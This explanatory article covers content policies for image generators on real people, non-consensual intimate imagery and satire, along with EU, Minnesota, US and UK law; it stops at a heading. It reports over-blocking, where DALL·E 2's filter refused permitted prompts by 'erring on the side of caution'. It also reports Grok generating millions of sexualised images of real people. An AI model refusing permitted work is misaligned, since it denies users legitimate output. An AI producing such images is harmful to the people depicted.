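# Writing an enforceable content policy for generative AI: real people, sexual content and satire of public figures

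## What a content policy for a generative model is

A content policy sets out what a generative AI product may and may not produce, and defines the terms that reviewers and software need to apply those rules. Generative products make new text, pictures, video or speech in response to a request, usually a written prompt, sometimes with an upload such as a photograph. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the published rules of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI 46 and Writer, a smaller startup, 14. Twenty-six developers banned harassment or abuse, while only nine restricted political content.

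Rules about real people are among the hardest to write. An identifiable person is a real person whom a viewer or listener can recognise from face, voice, body, name or context. Current generators can place such a person in nearly any scene. The gravest misuse is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude material of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Common ways of making it are nudification, in which AI makes a clothed person in a picture appear nude or nearly nude, and the face swap, which puts one person's face onto another person's body.

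Satire can use the same technology. It criticises or mocks through exaggeration, imitation or absurdity and is not meant to be taken as fact. Its usual target is a public figure, someone whose office, fame or part in a public controversy makes them a subject of public comment. A private individual has no public role that would justify comment by strangers. A developer that bans every unflattering picture of a real person also bans satire. Permitting all such pictures would allow the abuse too, and this is hardly an option for a large developer since the early 2026 scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images.

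### How it differs from a social network's rules

A social network judges a post that already exists, with an author, a caption, an audience and often a complaint from the person it concerns. Twitter acknowledged in its 2021 abuse policy (reprinted in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm 2026) that a message may look abusive in isolation but innocent within a longer conversation, so its staff might need to hear from the person targeted before acting.

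The developer of an image generator has to decide whether to allow a picture before it exists. The person it would show does not know about the request and cannot give a view on it. The developer can see the prompt, and perhaps an upload and some account history, but usually cannot tell where the picture will go. A picture of a mayor in prison clothes might end up in a satirical magazine, a private chat or a fake news report. However, the developer can prevent the harm outright by refusing the request, whereas a social network that removes a post cannot recall the copies.

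Social networks and developers also have different remedies. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two thirds had explicit rules for AI material. Most of those platforms extended their existing content rules to it and asked for disclosure. A network can also show a post to fewer people, as Twitter did. A developer mainly chooses between producing the material and refusing, but it has some options in between. One is provenance marking, a visible label or machine-readable mark showing that AI made the material. Another is to steer the model's answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that when software detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions that direct the answer away from harm.

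One company can have both roles. Gao and colleagues found platforms with their own generators, and such a company needs rules for making material as well as for posting it. Responsibility can also be split between companies. EU law calls the party that puts an AI system on the market the provider and the party that uses it the deployer, so a newspaper that illustrates its articles with another company's image generator is a deployer.

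### The layers of a policy

A content policy has several layers, and the web page that readers usually see is only one of them. Klyman separates acceptable use policies, which bind users through terms of service or a licence, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model will do. The layers below these are the definitions built into automatic checks and the guidance that human reviewers follow. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes enough of its layers to show that a rule can appear in one and be missing from the next, as with a request for a nude picture of a colleague.

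The public layer of a content policy is a set of rules for users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "non-consensual intimate content" and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user who breaks these rules may lose access to the service. The published rules do not stop the model from generating a prohibited image, so another part of the system has to do that.

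The next layer is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), sexual content involving minors is the only "prohibited" material, which the model must never produce. Erotica belongs to a less restricted class that artistic, scientific or news contexts can justify. The Spec covers the colleague's picture only indirectly, in a comment about a possible adult mode, where OpenAI promises a hard line against "sexual deepfakes and revenge porn". When users supply material to be translated, summarised or otherwise transformed, the model is to assume that they have the necessary rights and permissions, because the terms of use already require this.

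OpenAI left these gaps on purpose. It explains in the Spec that some violations depend on what people do with material afterwards, and that other parts of the system deal with them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. This division is reasonable as long as another layer actually contains the rules the Spec leaves out.

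A content policy may need rules that a classifier, a model that sorts prompts, uploads or outputs into allowed and blocked, doesn't cover. OpenAI's free moderation model for outside developers scores text and images against 13 categories, including "sexual", "violence" and "self-harm". None covers whether a person in an image is real, who they are or whether they consented. A nude of an invented adult and a nude of a real colleague would both count as "sexual". The categories for harassment and for sexual content involving minors apply only to text, so an image sent without words scores zero on both. (OpenAI has a separate image classifier for child abuse material, open to approved organisations.) OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. A developer who used them as the whole policy on real people would have no rule on consent.

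OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of classifier. The traditional kind learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It is never given the text of the policy, so it has to infer the rule from the labels, and it must be retrained whenever the rule changes. The newer kind takes both the written policy and the material as input and reasons about how the policy applies, so an edit to the text takes effect at once. OpenAI uses an internal version of this newer kind to check the output of its image generator and of Sora 2, its video generator.

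The newer method is slow, and in some launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of the total computing power. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In fields such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends what it flags to the slower method. The first check needs high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of violating requests, because the second never examines what the first lets through.

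Reviewer guidance is the layer outsiders know least about. In the terms for its image generator DALL·E 2, which Grimm also reprints, OpenAI warned users in 2022 that people, including contractors around the world, might review their prompts and uploads by hand. Each reviewer needed some working definition of, for example, harassment. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules, so the public can seldom check whether reviewers' definitions match the published ones.

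Published texts can also differ in strictness. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) barred users from editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent. That rule prohibited turning a friend's holiday photo into a cartoon without asking. The likeness rule of November 2026 probably allows it, because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a real photo.

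### An early example: DALL·E 2 in 2022

DALL·E 2 was one of the first image generators to reach a wide public. Its early content policy, from July 2022, barred users from creating, uploading or sharing images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm". It then listed eleven categories of such images, from hate and violence to politics, health and spam. It also required users to disclose the role of AI and to respect the rights of others.

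Parts of this policy were easy to apply. OpenAI barred images of public figures, including celebrities. It also barred uploads of any realistic face, even the user's own and even with consent. To enforce the second rule, a reviewer only had to check whether the upload contained a realistic face, so two reviewers would seldom have disagreed. The rule was crude. OpenAI presented it as a temporary measure against deepfakes and removed it that September.

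The opening sentence was much harder to apply. "G-rated" at least refers to an outside standard. The Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* explains that it is the least restrictive rating in the Motion Picture Association's system for films. But a panel assigns that rating after watching a finished film, so it gives little help in judging a one-sentence prompt. "Could cause harm" has no standard behind it. Nearly any picture of a real person could harm someone in some setting, so a strict reviewer could refuse almost everything and a lenient one almost nothing, and both decisions would be consistent with the text.

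The policy also prohibited much lawful speech. Its political category listed politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so it excluded ordinary editorial cartoons. The harassment category covered "mocking" an individual, and much of satire is mockery of individuals. The ban on images about the treatment or prevention of disease would have prohibited a poster for a vaccination clinic.

Grimm's first prompt asked for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. Grimm received a warning that the request might break the policy and that further violations could lead to suspension, but the warning did not name the rule. The rules on violence, shocking content and public figures could all have applied. Grimm criticises the policy for ignoring context and leaving users to guess. This is one user's openly hostile account, but the reprinted policy text supports both complaints. In OpenAI's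 defence, DALL·E 2 was by Grimm's account producing more than two million images a day by late September 2022. People could check only a sample of these, while the software of the time could enforce bans on whole subjects.

Users' complaints from the period mix up refusals that the policy required with refusals that it did not. In *Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports a rejected prompt about vestal virgins shopping for clocks at a flea market. Nothing in the policy forbade that scene, and the user suspected that the word "virgin" had set off the filter. Refusing requests that the policy allows is called over-blocking, and its rate is the false positive rate. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a help page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, and explained that the filter was built to "err on the side of caution".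 Another user in the thread could not see what was wrong with a portrait of Elon Musk on a plain white background. That refusal was correct under the policy's July 2022 wording, since Musk is a public figure. A better classifier would have fixed the first refusal, but allowing the portrait would have required a change to the policy itself. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas", as quoted in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025).

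### Four questions for every rule

The phrase "could cause harm" gave reviewers nothing specific to look for. A usable rule about real people has to address whom the material shows, what it shows, how realistic it is, and whether the person consented.

The first point separates real people from invented ones, and public figures from private individuals. The second covers nudity, sexual acts, violence, and ordinary scenes that never took place. The third is whether a depiction is realistic, meaning that it shows a person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the scene is absurd. A photographic image of a prime minister riding a dinosaur is realistic in this sense, but a line drawing of the same minister at a desk is not. The fourth is permission, which a developer can require in advance or presume until someone objects. Developers who presume it usually keep an opt-out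 list of people who have asked not to be depicted by the model. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance combined the two approaches by requiring explicit consent for edits of anyone's picture and offering public figures a form to ask not to be depicted.

OpenAI's own texts answer the four questions very unevenly.

| Text | Whom it shows | What it shows | How realistic | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 policy, July 2022 | Public figures barred | Eleven barred categories | Matters for uploaded faces | Needed to upload pictures of people; no help with realistic faces |
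| Image and video guidance, July 2025 | Any real individual | Edits of any kind; NCII; harassment | Not part of the rule on edits | Explicit consent for edits; opt-out for public figures |
| Usage policies, November 2026 | Anyone with a recognisable likeness | Intimate content; uses that confuse authenticity | Matters for likeness | Decides both rules |
| Moderation classifier, late 2026 | No category, except minors in text | Sexual content, violence, self-harm and others | No category | No category |

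### Why intent is a poor test

The four questions leave out the user's intent, although people often judge one another by it. A model has little access to intent, and an image generator often has only a single sentence to infer it from. OpenAI notes in its account of the Model Spec that the assistant rarely knows a user's intent or what will happen to the output. More information doesn't fully solve this problem. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which proposes a system for uncovering concealed intent in social networks of AI agents, concedes that identifying intent is "inherently subjective" because a moderator has to infer it from behaviour.

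Asking the user does not solve this, since a dishonest user will give whatever answer works. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It should still take into account a bad purpose that the user volunteers. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but decline once the user mentions buying the explosives. A stated good purpose is weak evidence, because anyone can type "this is a parody". Anyone can also type "she agreed to it", but the other person can confirm or deny her consent, and a developer can build a step in which she does so. For NCII the purpose hardly matters anyway, because a nude picture of a classmate does the same damage whether its maker meant it as revenge or as a joke.

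Purpose is still hard to keep out of the definitions. In 2022 OpenAI described sexual content as material "meant to arouse sexual excitement", and its moderation classifier continues to use almost the same phrase. A reviewer applying this definition to a picture of someone in a swimsuit has to guess the purpose from the pose, the framing and the prompt.

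## What the law requires of developers

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much a bad purpose should matter. A law that punishes only deliberate abuse does not reach a company whose general image generator undresses people on request, but one that applies regardless of purpose can punish a company that tried hard to prevent such pictures. The European Union and the US state of Minnesota made different choices in 2026. Most older laws apply to the people who make or share the pictures, or to the websites that host them. A developer's content policy can be stricter than these laws, but it cannot allow what they forbid.

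### The European Union's ban

In 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which added two bans to Article 5, the list of prohibited AI practices. One of them, point (ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. For example, someone who lets a friend retouch a holiday photo with AI has not agreed to a nude version of it. The ban includes audio, so developers of voice generators also need a rule on this.

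Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, which consent cannot make lawful. The only exception applies where national law recognises a defence. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives criminal investigations and red-teaming, tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as examples. Recitals are the reasons legislators attach to a law. They are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

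Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 700 million euros, and a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros up to 140,000 euros.

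### When a provider breaks the ban

Recital 12 allows companies to build a model that could generate nudes of real people. Article 5(1a) bans only two kinds of system, and only when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service.

The simpler case is a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, such as an app that promises to undress people in photographs. Good filters elsewhere in the product are no defence. A service for consensual adult material is treated differently, because point (ba) covers only material made without consent. Under recital 12, such a service should have a reliable way to collect the depicted person's consent and to prove it later. A tick-box for the uploader would hardly be enough.

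Most developers have to worry about the other case, a system they never meant for this use, such as a general photo editor. Its provider breaks the ban when all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- A user can obtain that outcome without significant technical modification.
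- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

Providers can now hardly deny that this misuse is foreseeable. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after X gained a new image editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. "Reproducible" seems to exclude a result that nobody can obtain again, though Article 5 does not define the word.

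The condition about technical modification matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. If a user must retrain the model before it will produce the material, the original provider has a good argument that the ban does not apply. That argument fails if the model produces the material as downloaded. Many cases will fall between these two, and the Regulation does not define when a modification becomes significant.

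The duty to correct misuse continues after release. A provider needs a channel for complaints, staff who act on them and a way to change the product. Recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could also track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. What counts as a reasonable correction for an open-source release depends on how the provider distributed the system. The provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it could correct the next version.

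Some edits of intimate material fall outside the ban. Under Article 5(1b), a system does not "manipulate" material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 mentions changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the brightness. Article 5 alone would not stop a photo editor from improving the quality of a stolen nude photograph, so a developer has good reason to set a stricter rule.

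### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 lists safeguards for every stage of a product's life. Before release, a provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, and design prompts and output controls with safety in mind. After release, it can place guardrails on prompts, classify or filter content, restrict how people use the product, detect abuse, and run a notice-and-action system, in which people report material and the provider responds. These safeguards are examples, and a provider need not adopt all of them, but it may still fail to comply even if it does.

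According to the recital, a safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood in the specific case. The provider must consider known and reasonably foreseeable misuse. That includes attempts to get round the safeguards, unless they require significant technical modification.

Neither Article 5(1a) nor the recital gives a figure for how effective a safeguard must be to count as "adequate". A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to undress someone would still let through 10,000 pictures if users made a million attempts. The two provisions also set different standards, since the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. A provider may find out only during an investigation that its filter was too weak.

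The recital contains a partial answer. One fixed rate would suit neither a small editing tool nor a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it would soon be out of date. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes more demanding as safeguards improve. Because the reduction must also be sufficient, a provider cannot excuse a poor filter by pointing to equally poor competitors. These are fair reasons for a flexible standard, but they still leave the provider uncertain. The practical response is for providers to test their safeguards before release and keep the results, because without records they will struggle to show that anything worked "demonstrably".

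The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the two bans until 8 January 2027. Even the final version is unlikely to settle what "adequate" means. The Commission describes its guidelines on the Act's earlier prohibitions as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the new guidelines will probably have the same status. They may still matter a great deal in practice, because the Commission enforces part of the ban itself.

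### Deployers, private users and regulators

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A newspaper may therefore illustrate its articles with an image generator whose provider neglected the safeguards, and it does not break the ban if the generator produces a nude by accident. But the newspaper would break the ban if it set out to make a fake nude of a real politician, whether the generator lacked safeguards or the newspaper bypassed them.

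Purpose works better as a test here than in a content policy, because a regulator can examine a deployer's whole series of prompts and how the deployer used the results.

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photo into a nude is therefore not a deployer, but may be committing a crime under national law. Recital 15 expressly keeps prosecution possible, and recital 16 preserves national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. A provider could face both regulatory action and a claim from the person depicted.

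The regulator depends on how a product is built. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises a system when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The Commission also has enforcement powers over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other cases. If OpenAI builds an image tool on its own general-purpose model, it will normally deal with the AI Office, while a small firm that builds an app on OpenAI's model will deal with a national authority.

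### The EU's reasoning on free expression

The EU legislators accept in recital 14 that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justify this interference by the need to protect other people's rights and argue that the bans are narrow. The ban on intimate material applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people in which AI increases the nudity or explicitness without consent. Providers of general systems have to take reasonable and adequate measures, but they do not have to guarantee a perfect result.

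Neither ban has an exception for satire or art. A realistic fake nude of a prime minister needs the prime minister's consent, however serious its political point. A crude cartoon of the same scene is lawful under point (ba) because it is not realistic. This limits satirists little, since they can criticise a politician in many other ways.

A greater concern is that the law gives cautious companies a financial reason to over-block. A provider risks a very large fine if its filter lets too much through, but the new provisions contain no penalty for a filter that also refuses lawful cartoons and nude paintings. The recital's defence of the law as narrow does not address this problem.

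### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law is shorter and stricter. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, usually called HF 1606, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify a picture or video with it, or from doing it for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. The law applies if the result shows an intimate part that the original did not, and looks so real that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable individual.

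HF 1606 exempts tools that require technical skill, which it defines as the substantial use of a human creator's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. The exemption would normally cover a traditional photo-editing program, in which the user has to do the work by hand. The law can therefore prohibit one company's program from generating a picture that a user could legally make by hand in another company's program.

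The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue the company for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The Act has no exception for a company that took precautions, and *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives, describes none. The Act also has no exception for consent, so a woman who asks an AI service for a realistic nude picture of herself could make that service liable.

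Lawmakers passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, according to the attorney general's office. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota, which usually opposes restrictions on speech, also supported it. In *HF 1606* (2026), the group backed a ban on access to what it called "this harmful technology".

Other states have not gone as far. Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* that the owner of a website or app in Texas is liable for a nudified picture if they knew the person had not consented, or if they failed to remove it promptly on notice. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, California also has a law aimed at the operators of nudification services, while Florida and Utah require platforms to remove intimate images on request.

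### xAI's lawsuit

HF 1606 took effect on 1 August 2026. Five days earlier, xAI had sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in federal court. The company accepted that the state may prohibit distributing fake nudes without consent. But it argued that HF 1606 went far beyond this aim and violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech.

xAI's main complaint was that a company is liable whenever a user succeeds in making a prohibited picture, whatever the company knew or did to prevent it. Its lawyers calculated that 100,000 such pictures could cost "an eye-popping $50 billion", as the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) reports. This sum assumes the maximum penalty for every picture, which a court need not impose. Even a small fraction of it would still be a serious threat to a company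 whose filter stops nearly everything.

xAI also objected that the term "intimate part" was too broad. According to News From The States, one of the company's examples was an AI picture that President Donald Trump had posted of himself, the vice president and cabinet members in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. xAI argued that the law could prohibit the picture because the men's chests were bare.

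Minnesota replied that the law regulates a tool, not speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares punishing distribution alone to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. A removal law can help only after someone finds the picture, and more than half of victims do not know who made theirs. xAI said it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to a national child protection centre in 2026, and the state argued that this showed existing laws had not stopped the abuse. On consensual images, the state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera.

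The state's answer on satire is weaker. It argued that HF 1606 "fully exempts parody and satire", because parody cannot reasonably be taken as fact and the law covers only realistic results. But the law's test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether the viewer would believe the scene. Viewers of a lifelike picture of a governor wrestling a bear bare-chested might know that the scene is fake and still believe that the chest is his. The state also wrote in the same brief that a shirtless picture of a politician is acceptable as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, which suggests that an AI generator might well be liable for such a picture.

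### The present status of Minnesota's law

Two early rulings went against xAI because it had waited too long. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank, in his *Order* (2026), refused to block the law before it took effect. He noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and three days before the law was due to start. The delay suggested to him that the harm was not immediate.

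The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case on 18 August. It argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no side on whether the court should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On 4 September, Frank denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit. He again cited the delay, found no irreparable harm to the company and wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. The ruling therefore does not indicate whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

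On 2 October, about two months after HF 1606 took effect, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026; CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it reveals little about how the judges view the First Amendment argument.

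Other developers may not be able to rely on this pause. xAI asked the court to stop enforcement against xAI, and it is unclear from news reports whether the order protects anyone else. The order also might not prevent victims from suing companies privately, because the defendant is the attorney general. If Minnesota wins the appeal, the law could return at short notice. A developer that already blocks realistic nudes of real people would then have little to change, except in any service it offers to consenting adults.

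### Removal duties and offences elsewhere

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime under certain conditions to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. For forgeries of adults, the conditions include that the image does not concern a matter of public interest and that the publisher intends or causes harm. Making an image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

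The Act also requires certain websites and apps to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026 and applies mainly to services that let the public share material with one another. An image generator probably has to comply if it has a public gallery, but probably not if it only returns pictures to the user who asked for them. Companies that offer both a generator and a public gallery need safeguards for the first and a removal process for the second.

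The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual forgeries a federal right to sue. Their claims would mainly be against the people who make or share the forgeries. The Act would allow damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The US Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needed House approval.

The law in England and Wales applies to users at an earlier stage than US federal law does. Since February 2026, it has been a crime there to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if the image is never shared. A user can therefore commit a crime with a single successful prompt, which is a strong reason for developers to refuse such prompts.

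The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where users share material, search engines and publishers of pornography. As in the United States, a generator with a public feed is more clearly covered than one without. In early 2026 the government announced that it would amend its Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools and to require platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours or face fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Developers who offer products in Britain need to check when each measure takes effect.

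| Law | Act covered | Who is bound | Exception for satire or art | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | Offering or using AI that makes realistic intimate material without consent | Providers and deployers | None, but unrealistic depictions fall outside | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(bb) | Offering or using AI that makes child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
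| Minnesota HF 1606 (on hold since 2 October 2026) | Letting users nudify pictures, or doing it for them | Owners and operators of websites, apps and software | None for AI tools; tools that need technical skill are exempt | Up to $500,000 per use; damages |
| US Take It Down Act, offence | Publishing intimate images without consent | Anyone who publishes | None by name; matters of public concern fall outside the offence for adults | Fine or prison |
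| US Take It Down Act, removal | Failing to remove material within 48 hours of a valid request | Websites and apps where users share material | None | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill passed by the Senate) | Making or sharing sexual forgeries without consent | Mainly the people who make or share them | None by name | Damages of $150,000 or $250,000 |
| Creation offence, England and Wales | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Individual users | None by name; the image must look like a photo or film | Criminal penalty |
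| UK removal duty (announced February 2026) | Failing to remove reported images within 48 hours | Online platforms | None announced | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

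## The rule against sexual images of real people

The EU ban and Minnesota's HF 1606 both target lifelike intimate images of real people, but they differ on which body parts count and on whether consent matters. A developer with users in many countries needs one rule that a reviewer can apply to a single request. One workable rule is that the product does not make realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexual activity, without their valid consent. A request breaks this rule only if every element is present, so each element needs a definition.

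### An identifiable person

HF 1606, the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, has a practical definition of "identifiable". A person is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it. A picture of a woman's back can therefore qualify if it shows her unusual tattoo or has her name in the caption.

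A developer can apply this rule without knowing who the person is. If a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a nude version, the rule applies as long as the photograph appears to show a real person. An upload is the best evidence a system can have that a request involves someone real. The next best is a name in the prompt, or a description that fits only one person, such as the head teacher of a particular school. Without any of these, a developer could compare the finished picture with photographs of known people, but that requires a database of faces and protects only the people in it.

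The usual mistake is to rely on a list of famous names, which does little to protect private individuals. In February 2026, three women told Minnesota lawmakers that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. One said that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women.

Users will sometimes say that AI made the face in an upload. Software cannot reliably confirm this, so the safer rule is to treat every lifelike upload as showing a real person. This will inconvenience a novelist who uploads a portrait of an invented character made with another program.

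### A realistic depiction

Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the realism test to the person depicted, not the scene. A lifelike nude of a minister counts as realistic even if the body looks nothing like the minister's own, because the depiction need not match the person's actual appearance. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

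Minnesota's test, which depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe about the body, usually gives the same answer as the EU's, but the two can differ when viewers know that AI invented the body. If a lifelike nude of a singer has a large "made with AI" label, viewers may not believe that they are seeing her body. HF 1606 might then not cover the picture, though it would still break the EU ban. Yokota (2026) makes a similar point in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, noting that describing material as fictional does not supply the missing consent. The EU test is better for a content policy because viewers still see the singer naked even when a label tells them the picture is fake.

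The finished picture is the best evidence of realism, because a prompt that asks for "a painting" can produce something close to a photograph. The developer therefore has to check the output before the user sees it. Reviewers most often go wrong by judging whether the scene is believable instead of whether the picture looks lifelike. For example, they approve a lifelike nude of a minister because it shows the minister riding a dragon.

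Reviewers can also be too lenient with clumsy fakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, notes that early face swaps were less realistic but still extremely harmful to the people they showed. A picture should count as realistic if it looks like a photograph, even a bad one, but not if it looks like a drawing.

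### Intimate parts and sexual activity

Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Minnesota's list as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". Minnesota's list adds the groin and inner thigh, and does not limit "breast" to women or require that any part be bare. The Minnesota Legislature's first draft of the bill used a narrower definition from a different section of state law.

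xAI's examples of what this wide list might cover included the picture of President Trump and his cabinet in swimwear, politicians in a boxing ring, and a male politician as a shirtless strongman. If a man's chest counts as a breast, all of these could be unlawful. Shorts create a similar problem because they can show the inner thigh. A user who has a photo of a mayor in a suit and asks for a picture of her running a marathon will probably get one that shows her inner thighs. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) also called the definition very broad and gave the inner thigh as an example.

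The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the law protects a person's choice about what to show in a particular image. On this reading, the law applies when AI puts a speedo on someone who was fully clothed in the original photo, but not when the image shows a competitive swimmer who chose to appear in one. The office also denied that the law covers xAI's pictures of politicians, and pointed out that the state's supreme court could still read the definition narrowly.

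This argument works well for the speedo, because most people would object if a stranger undressed them that far, but it is much weaker for shorts. The mayor did not choose to appear in running clothes in that picture either, but few people would call the result an intimate image. A rule that prohibits both edits will block many harmless requests.

The EU's list is therefore the better starting point. Reviewers can apply it by looking at the picture, but the word "female" needs a note because they cannot check anyone's legal sex. The simplest instruction is that the list covers the breasts of anyone who appears to be a woman or is known to live as one.

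Recital 12 does not define "sexually explicit activity", so the policy has to. A usable definition covers intercourse, oral sex and masturbation, whether real or simulated, even if a sheet hides the bodies.

A classifier can check the output for the listed body parts and acts. The common error is to measure bare skin instead. Such a filter would block a picture of a swimming team and might allow one of a woman in a coat with one breast exposed.

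### Changes to an existing picture

When a user uploads a picture, the system can compare the original with the output. The EU ban's exception for harmless edits depends on such a comparison. Removing a towel or a censor's black bar increases exposure, so the exception does not cover it.

Reviewers should make the comparison separately for each person. If a user puts a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic video, the exception does not apply, even though the video shows no more skin than before. The colleague was not in the original, so all of her exposure is new.

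When a user requests an image without uploading one, reviewers have no original to compare with the output. HF 1606 refers to an intimate part "not depicted in an original unaltered image", wording that fits these requests poorly. The EU ban avoids this problem because it covers generation as well as manipulation. Reviewers can treat the person as fully dressed at the start.

### Boundary cases

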